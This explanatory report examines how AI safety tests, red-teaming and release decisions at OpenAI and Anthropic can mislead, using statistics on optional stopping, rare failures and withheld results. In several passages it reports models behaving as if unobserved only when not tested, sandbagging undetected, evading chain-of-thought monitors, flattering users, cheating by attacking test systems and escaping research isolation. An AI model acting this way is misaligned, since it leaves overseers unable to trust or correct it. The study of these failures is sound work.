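Suppose a safeguard has 100 weaknesses and testers find 20. The developer blocks those 20, repeats the same attacks, and none succeeds. The fix might also have closed 60 of the other weaknesses, leaving 20, or closed none of them, leaving 80. The repeated attacks would fail in both cases, so testers need new attacks to distinguish them.

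METR applies a similar principle when it fixes spurious failures on one set of tasks and then measures the model on another. Testers rechecking a safeguard should be free to invent new attacks as well as vary old ones, because a filter that recognises one form of an attack may miss another. They also need enough time. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop the attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, so a one-hour retest that found nothing would be weak evidence that the safeguards had been fixed.

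OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards after that attack. The institute tried to check the result but could not verify the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI did have evidence from separate red-teaming campaigns it had commissioned from outside experts. The launch version blocked every confirmed high-severity hacking attack those campaigns had found.

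That is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about from those campaigns. The experts worked on several successive versions of the safeguards, so they may well have tried new attacks on the later ones, but the result OpenAI reports for the launch version covers only attacks already found. The final safeguards may have been much stronger than the ones the institute defeated, but OpenAI published the system card without an independent retest that could confirm this.

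## Stopping tests early

Rerunning a test gives a team a second chance after a bad result. A team can gain a similar advantage within a single test by deciding when to stop it based on the results so far, which statisticians call optional stopping. Running out of time is a different problem, although either can lead to a launch after too little testing.

Suppose a team has until Friday to measure how often a model misbehaves. If it stops on Friday regardless of the results, its estimate may be far off, but over many such tests the errors average out. If it stops on Wednesday because the results look good, or gets another week only when they look bad, the errors no longer average out.

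OpenAI and Anthropic set the deadlines of one week for GPT-4o and 24 hours for Mythos Preview before the results came in. Such a deadline leaves little evidence, and it can also lower a capability score by cutting off long tasks, since models do better with a larger budget. It has these effects whether or not the developer likes the early results.

### What a clean run can rule out

Thin evidence is easiest to measure when a test finds no failures at all. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean, independent trials, set the chance of such a run, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%:

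(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.1%, and a model failing at that rate would still fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million clean trials.

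The limit is an upper bound on the real failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 trials without a failure, a model that never fails gets the same 1% limit as one that sometimes fails but happened not to in those trials. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

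How far a clean run should change someone's mind depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the chance that it has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance falls only to about 44%. For rates of one in a million and one in two million, even 100,000 clean prompts lower it only to 49%.

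A benchmark run with no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against very rare ones. For rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones, rather than larger benchmarks. If an attack would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, one failed attempt makes the odds that the safeguard is strong nine times higher. It would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much if the weak safeguard failed on 0.1% of prompts and the strong one on 0.05%. These percentages are illustrative, and a team would have to try the attack on safeguards it already knew to be weak or strong before relying on such figures.

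### Why real use is different

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten runs of the same prompt are not ten independent trials, as the earlier example with 30 prompts showed. Attackers break the second assumption. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 defeats a safeguard. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online. The number of failures then depends on how quickly people find and share the prompt, and hardly at all on how rare it is.

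The way people ordinarily use a model also changes. A company might test a model that answers questions and, six months later, connect it to the company's email and payment systems. Earlier trials that found no problems would provide little evidence about how the model handles money.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary from one attempt to the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without using tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had drawn at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

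The researchers also found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who tries each request only once can easily miss a failure that millions of users will find by accident.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A team that can't run 30 million trials can try to predict rare failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query in a test set, they measured the probability that the model would give a particular bad answer, even if it never did so in the test. They then tracked how the highest probability grew as they added queries.

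The growth followed a regular pattern. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the bad answer about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

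They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a team with 900 clean results and no forecast would know much less.

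Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but can miss the same instructions in other words. Measuring the probability of any useful answer required repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the compute needed by altering a model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sampling from that version, and weighting each answer to correct for the change.

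For example, if a harmful answer has a one-in-10,000 chance in the real model and a one-in-ten chance in the unsafe version, each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of one. In 500 samples, the real model would probably produce none. The unsafe version would produce about 50, and 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. On the models the researchers tested, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They also used the results to forecast the risk from new queries. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it.

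Both methods work best when future queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in how people use a model or attackers who learn from failed attempts, and they simulated launches with at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. A forecast can extend a clean result to more queries of the same kind, but it would not have replaced the two months in which GPT-4's testers were still discovering what to look for.

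### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a team assumes that a model is over the limit until the results show otherwise, and passes it only if an unsafe model would produce results that good less than 5% of the time. If the team looks at the results once, at the end, a model right at the limit has a 5% chance of a false pass. If it checks the running total several times and stops at the first pass, the chance rises. The table gives figures from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017), which is about medical trials.

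| Looks at the accumulating results | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

These figures are for the usual medical test, which can go wrong in either direction. For a test that can only go wrong by passing an unsafe model, the chance of that error with five looks at the data is about 13%.

Five separate tests with fresh data would give a 23% chance of at least one false pass. Repeated looks raise the chance less because each look includes all the earlier data. If the team never stopped looking, a model exactly at the limit would eventually pass, while a model far over it would probably keep failing.

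Early results vary widely because they rest on little data. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. With 143 people in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, a statistically significant difference. At the end of the trial, the same gap of 16 people was well within the range of chance.

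In medicine, a few small trials had suggested by the early 2000s that cooling people to 33–34 °C after a cardiac arrest saved lives. Their combined result only just reached the usual 5% significance threshold. International guidelines recommended cooling for the next ten years, during which nobody ran another trial comparing it with leaving patients' temperature alone. When a larger trial compared 33 °C with 36 °C, the apparent benefit disappeared. Wetterslev and colleagues suspect that researchers had treated the borderline result as an unofficial signal to stop testing.

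A flexible launch date can have the same effect. Suppose a team launches if the model passes after one week, and otherwise tests for a second week and combines all the data. Checking the results twice in this way raises the chance of a false pass to about 8%. If the team instead required a pass at both checks, the chance would fall to about 2%, but it would also hold back more safe models.

Red teams often stop for the opposite reason, when they find a failure. A team that stops at the first failure and reports "one in *n* attempts" tends to overstate the failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, such reports average about 4.7%. Stopping there can also hide how serious the failure is. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end once harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could do anything with it.

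In the public accounts of GPT-4o, o3, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, nobody describes a team ending a safety test because the score looked good. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a decision, since developers seldom say in a system card when they first looked at a score.

### What a reader who sees everything can conclude

Many Bayesian statisticians would object that the reason for stopping a test shouldn't matter. Under Bayes' rule, you start with a belief about the model and update it according to how well each possibility explains the results, and the team's hopes don't change what the model did.

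Suppose a safe model misbehaves in 5% of runs and an unsafe one in 20%. A clean run is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. A run with misbehaviour is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or a quarter, as likely. After 19 clean runs and one bad one, multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 6.5 to 1 in favour of the safe model. If you started at 50%, you should now be about 87% sure that the model is safe. You should be equally sure whether the team planned 20 runs from the start or stopped there because it liked the results so far. The decision to stop depended only on results that you can also see, so it gives you no extra information.

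The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. The regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model sees every result and is never deceived, but still approves some bad products because the company stops researching as soon as the evidence is good enough for approval.

The reader also needs sensible starting beliefs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that Bayesian evidence is unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions. A real model could have any failure rate, not just 5% or 20%, so the reader has to decide how plausible each rate is before seeing the results. If those starting beliefs are badly wrong, a team that stops testing when the results happen to look good can still mislead the reader.

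If a team publishes only the pass that followed two fails, as in the earlier example of reruns, readers who don't know about the fails will be misled, however carefully they update on the pass. The same problem arises if the team stops testing because of something it never recorded, such as an odd reply in an informal chat.

### Apollo's test without a verdict

Apollo Research stopped testing Claude Opus 4.6 without reaching a conclusion about the model's alignment. Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before releasing the model. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and stated that its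 testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, took this to mean that Apollo had not been given enough time. That may be right, but the statement, which Apollo co-wrote, doesn't specify how long Apollo had or whether it asked for more time. It gives two combined reasons, that the model recognised the tests and that there was too little time to build better ones.

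More runs of the same tests would not have solved the problem. Suppose a misaligned model has a 90% chance of recognising a set of tests, and behaves perfectly on every run if it does. A well-behaved model would pass every run, and the misaligned one would have at least a 90% chance of doing the same. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was misaligned, even a million clean runs could lower that only to 47%. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said after the release that it was getting harder to distinguish a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one "merely responding to the test".

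The UK AI Security Institute reached only a narrow result after testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for three working days. It found no cases in which the model sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for its predecessor. But when shown pairs of conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. The institute warned that the model might behave differently outside a test, might sabotage research extremely rarely, or might wait until it was confident it wouldn't be noticed.

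The institute and Apollo both ended short tests honestly. The institute had asked a specific question, so it could publish a finding and state its limits. Apollo was trying to judge alignment more generally and decided that a weak answer would be worse than none.

### How "nothing found" turns into a pass

A test without a verdict can look like a pass when people repeat only part of the result. Apollo said in its statement that it had found no egregious misalignment. Someone who quoted only that part could truthfully write that an outside group had tested Opus 4.6 and found nothing seriously wrong. Readers would take this as reassurance, which Apollo had deliberately declined to give. Anthropic avoided this by calling the results inconclusive and printing Apollo's explanation in full.

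For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises caution with statements such as "no serious adverse effects were seen" and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A reviewer of AI safety tests would also ask whether the model could tell it was being tested.

"No significant difference" causes similar confusion. Suppose a small trial finds that people do a dangerous task 1.3 times as well with a model as without it, and the plausible range runs from 0.7 to 2.4. The range includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the range also includes a doubling, which might alarm the developer. The trial was too small to show whether the model is harmless.

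Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this reason. In these, the developer chooses the largest effect it would accept and claims safety only if the whole plausible range of the effect lies below that limit. A small trial makes this kind of test harder to pass, whereas it makes an ordinary significance test easier to pass. They also recommend trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

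### Rules that allow early stopping

Looking at results early is often sensible. If a model is plainly dangerous after two days, the team shouldn't have to spend another eight proving it. But repeated looks produce more false positives. In the 1970s, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated that ten looks at a 5% significance level give a false positive almost 20% of the time. Medical researchers solved much of this problem decades ago by requiring stronger evidence at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, a level of 1.07% at each look brings the total back to 5%.

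When researchers look at the data five times, one common method requires a p-value below about 1.6% at every look. Another sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it to about 4% by the last look. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke. The researchers planned to look at the data when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the 690 patients had completed follow-up. The evidence already met the stricter standard at the first look, and they stopped enrolling patients.

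These methods suit a few planned checks of the results. AI testers may want to check after every run, which newer methods allow by using an e-process, a running score that rises and falls like a gambler's money. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to audits in which the tester chooses each new case after seeing the last. *CELEUS* (2026) applies it to measuring a language model's average risk from a selected sample of cases.

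The earlier example with failure rates of 5% and 20% gives a simple rule. The team assumes that the model misbehaves in at least 20% of runs and bets against that assumption:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each clean run, multiply the score by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.1875.
3. After each run with misbehaviour, multiply it by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25.
4. Pass the model if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1. If the rate is higher, the team loses money on average. If 100 teams test such models, each starting with 1 and stopping if it reaches 20, together they can't expect to end with more than 100, so on average at most five of them can reach 20. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, however often a team checks its results.

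| Runs with misbehaviour | Total runs needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 45 |

A team that fixed the number of runs in advance could pass the model after 14 clean runs, so a team free to stop at any time needs four more in the best case. Testing a model that actually misbehaves 5% of the time would take about 33 runs on average.

Allowing early stopping also adds relatively few runs when testing for rarer failures, but the rule of three still applies. To reject a failure rate of one in 1,000 in favour of one in 10,000, the team would need about 3,330 clean runs, compared with about 3,000 in a fixed test. A single failure would add about 2,560 more runs.

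The rule protects against repeated looks at the results, but not against bad tests or missing data. A model that recognises the test can still pass it. Throwing out one bad run as a glitch quadruples the score, as much as eight clean runs would. The team also has to choose the rates and the passing score before it starts, and it can't reset the score to 1 after bad results.

Testing can also take a long time if the true rate lies between the two that the team chose. At a rate of about 11%, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall. Wetterslev and colleagues suggest that a similar drawback kept Abraham Wald's 1945 version of this method from being widely used in medical trials.

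A deadline may therefore arrive before the score reaches 20. If the score is 6 on Friday, the team has some evidence that the model is safe but not enough for a pass. If executives grant another week, the team can continue testing from 6, and the chance of a false pass will still be at most 5%.

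## How results become a release decision and a published report

When test results are encouraging but fall short of a pass, someone has to choose whether to launch, wait or add safeguards, and what to tell the public. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who run the tests advise on the launch, but senior executives decide.

### Who reads the results

Three Anthropic teams tested Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities: one for biology, one for hacking and a new one called Takeoff Intel. They summarised their findings in a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both. Anthropic then consulted outside experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team commented again. That team could object, but the two executives made what Anthropic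 calls "the ultimate determination".

OpenAI has a similar division of labour. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that directors must consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. It says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

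In November 2026 OpenAI published a fuller description, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards need a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees can use the model outside the isolated research systems, it must undergo tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and re-examines the alerts from internal use. The most capable models also go to outside testers. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

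The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI also still decides how much evidence is enough. The bigger change is that the company now has to make a safety decision well before launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI called that an aspiration.

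It matters who decides even when everyone reads the evidence honestly. Imagine that a delay costs a company $50 million and would prevent an accident costing $5 billion. The delay is worth it if the chance of the accident is above 1%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves it money only when the chance is above 10%. A safety researcher who counts all the damage and an executive who counts only the company's share will disagree about every model with a chance between 1% and 10%. Telling directors to consider only the mission is an attempt to keep the executive's calculation out of safety decisions.

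### Opus 4.6 and the change of evidence

Anthropic's hardest judgement on Opus 4.6 concerned the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches when it can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which benchmark tasks could rule out that ability. Anthropic then based its conclusion mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on the survey of 16 employees.

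There is a good case for changing the evidence at that point. Reaching a rule-out mark didn't show that the model could do a researcher's job, because most of the tasks were short and the threshold requires a model to work reliably over long periods. People who use a model every day may notice that it loses track of a project, which a benchmark of short tasks can't reveal. Doctors also change the kind of evidence when they follow a suspicious scan with a biopsy, because a biopsy is the better test.

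Anthropic had already used an internal survey as one of its tests for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute. The survey carried more weight for Opus 4.6.

Nobody knows whether the survey was the better test. Its respondents worked for the company that wanted to launch the model, and sixteen people who use the same tools can all miss an ability that those tools fail to bring out. The survey had no pass mark, so it is hard to say what result would have changed the conclusion. The order of events also matters, because Anthropic might have trusted the benchmarks if they had cleared the model while several employees thought it could replace a researcher.

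When a team uses a second test to clear models that the first one couldn't, the errors of the second can dominate. Say the benchmarks wrongly clear 5% of models that are over the threshold, and the survey wrongly clears 30% of the rest. Together they clear

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33.5%

of the models they should stop, and nearly all of those mistakes come from the survey. Better benchmarks would barely help. The company would need a better second test, such as a set of long research projects with agreed standards for success.

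Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling out these thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". It repeated the sentence with the next model, Opus 4.6, and said that it "may" build longer tasks, though it also expected to rely more on expert judgement.

Anthropic had to change some of its evidence, because benchmarks that a model has already beaten can't show that it is below a capability threshold. The replacement evidence was the weak point. Anthropic partly protected itself when it launched Opus 4.5 by promising to write a sabotage risk report to the AI R&D-4 standard for every frontier model more capable than that one, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. It said it wanted to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments". Anthropic therefore had to write the report whatever the survey found, but the public couldn't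 read it until 10 February, after the newer model had launched.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced the opposite conflict when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, because the metrics were good but some of the people involved were worried. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and explained the mistake the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

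Before the launch, the model had done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations and in small trials that compared users' reactions to the old and new versions. A few expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI launched the model based on the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

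The user trials were worse than uninformative about this fault, because people tend to like flattery. Here is an example with invented figures. Start with a 10% chance that an update is sycophantic. Users prefer 90% of sycophantic updates but only 60% of sound ones, so a good trial makes sycophancy 1.5 times as likely relative to soundness. Testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, which is a ratio of 5. If the two signals are independent, the odds of sycophancy are

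(1 ÷ 9) × 5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.83

or a chance of about 45%. The testers' unease alone would have put the chance at 36%. In this example the happy users should make an executive more worried, yet it is easy to see why someone would count them on the other side.

This is one of the few public cases in which a developer has admitted both that it discounted a warning and that doing so led to a bad release. It is weak evidence about deadlines, since OpenAI did not blame one, and it concerned a fault in behaviour rather than a catastrophic capability. The testers may also look wiser in hindsight than they were. Their unease would deserve less weight if they felt that something was off before half of all launches and most of those launches went well, but outsiders have no record of such false alarms.

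OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy.

Anthropic gave human impressions of Opus 4.6 more weight than worrying benchmarks, while OpenAI gave good measurements of GPT-4o more weight than worrying human impressions. Each choice is defensible, and two cases don't establish a pattern, but in both the company gave more weight to the more reassuring kind of evidence. A company could guard against this by deciding before testing which kind will take precedence if they conflict, or by requiring both to be favourable.

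### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

In August 2026, OpenAI accepted an unwelcome result, at least initially. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

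| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra, and pauses work on it that doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
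| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra. After the Astra finding, the company separately stopped any Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, even if the company never plans to release it. But OpenAI chose to act before it was sure that Astra had reached that threshold.

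Further tests made the result more alarming, and OpenAI reported them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, which could have been an excuse to dismiss the score. Instead, it built a second version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file.

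From then on the decision depended on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes closer isolation of research systems, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. For the public version, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

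The results on Astra's own behaviour were mostly encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding software. Sol cheated in 55% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work without extra instructions, Sol caused an unintended, harmful outcome in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. In another test, Astra still tried to get round a warning in 19% of runs, down from 64%, though most of those situations had low stakes.

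OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra and counted about half as many serious signs of misalignment as with Sol. Graders looked for these signs in the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before acting. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. If graders could spot 80% of Sol's misconduct and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while behaving just as badly. The cheating and office tests are better evidence because they counted what the models did. They make a real improvement likely, but the replay can't be used to measure its size.

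The same finding weakens a safeguard OpenAI partly relies on, monitors that read the model's chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade these monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI disclosed this prominently in the system card and in *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day. It argued that most of the evidence came from runs in which testers had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke rules less often than Sol without such instructions.

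OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. No single test produced that conclusion, so OpenAI had to weigh better refusals, better behaviour and restricted access against greater ability and a less readable chain of thought. When it announced the conclusion on 1 September, it was still carrying out a new wave of red teaming with its latest automated attackers. Two days later it released the model and reported that it had done new rounds of red teaming. The last results may well have been good, but a company will find it harder to change its mind once it has publicly declared its safeguards sufficient.

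A later incident gives some evidence about the training safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work, much longer than the 30 minutes in the August rule, if that rule applied to this alert. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Monitoring had caught a failure of isolation less than a month after the company judged its new requirements good enough to restart the large run. Because the failure was in research systems, it doesn't show that the public release was a mistake.

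Anthropic and OpenAI had both found that their tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic turned to other evidence and concluded that Opus 4.6 was below it. OpenAI acted as though Astra might be above it until further tests confirmed that it was. OpenAI's approach is safer if the model is above the threshold, but leads to unnecessary precautions if it is not. Astra's ability was also easier to demonstrate, because a working attack on a browser is much less open to dispute than a judgment about whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

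### What silence should mean

The people who decide whether to release a model can ask for any result, while everyone else sees only what the company publishes. In theory that shouldn't matter much, because readers can treat a missing result as a bad one.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this argument in 1981. For example, five developers have models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test, where higher is safer. They can hide a score but can't lie about it. If all of them stay silent, readers assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with the lowest score is still silent, and readers can infer that its model scored 20.

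Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that the argument fails if readers aren't sure the developer ran the test. They can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad score or no score, so they have to rate it somewhere between the two. A developer with a bad score can then get a better rating by withholding it.

The effect is easy to calculate if every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Let *q* be the chance that the developer ran the test. It will hide any score below

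100 × √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

and readers will rate a silent developer at exactly that level.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | It hides scores below | Silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If there is a 75% chance that a developer has tested its model, a developer whose model scored 5 can say nothing and get the same rating as one whose model scored 33. Sensible readers judge the silent developers correctly on average, but they can't tell which of them has the dangerous model.

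With frontier models, the uncertainty is often greater than this. A reader may know that a developer could have run a famous public benchmark, but not that it has built a private test for some new kind of manipulation, so the reader won't notice if the private test's result is missing. A result can also be missing without the developer hiding anything. OpenAI had no sycophancy score to publish in April 2025 because it had no launch test for sycophancy.

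Careful developers also withhold some details responsibly, because a full account of what a model got right about a pathogen might help someone misuse it. This lets a less careful developer give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing score. Readers could draw much firmer conclusions from missing results if they had a dated list of planned tests, which is one purpose of preregistration.

### What STREAM asks for

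A reporting standard attacks the problem from another direction, by making omissions easier to see. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It works as a template for developers and as a marking scheme for readers. Among other things, a developer should report:

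- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- the exact version of the model, and the safeguards active during the test
- how it drew out the model's best performance
- typical results, such as the average and the highest score, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
- what would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, and whether it recorded this in advance
- how long its staff had to interpret the results before the launch
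- any notable disagreement about what the results meant

The last three would reveal much about release pressure. A developer can describe every benchmark correctly without telling readers that its reviewers had only an afternoon to consider the scores. An answer about time would have been useful for GPT-4o in 2024, when the team warned that there would be little time for analysis. If the standard had existed then and covered tests of behaviour, an entry for disagreements could have revealed the testers' unease about the 2025 update.

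If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Readers can then distinguish justified omissions from convenient ones, provided the body sees enough to judge.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could score highly by thoroughly describing a weak benchmark. Its summary checklist also has no entry for evaluations that the developer ran but didn't report, which makes missing details much easier to spot than missing tests. A simple addition would be a count of all the evaluations the developer started in each risk area, with a reason for each one it didn't report.

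### What reviewers found missing

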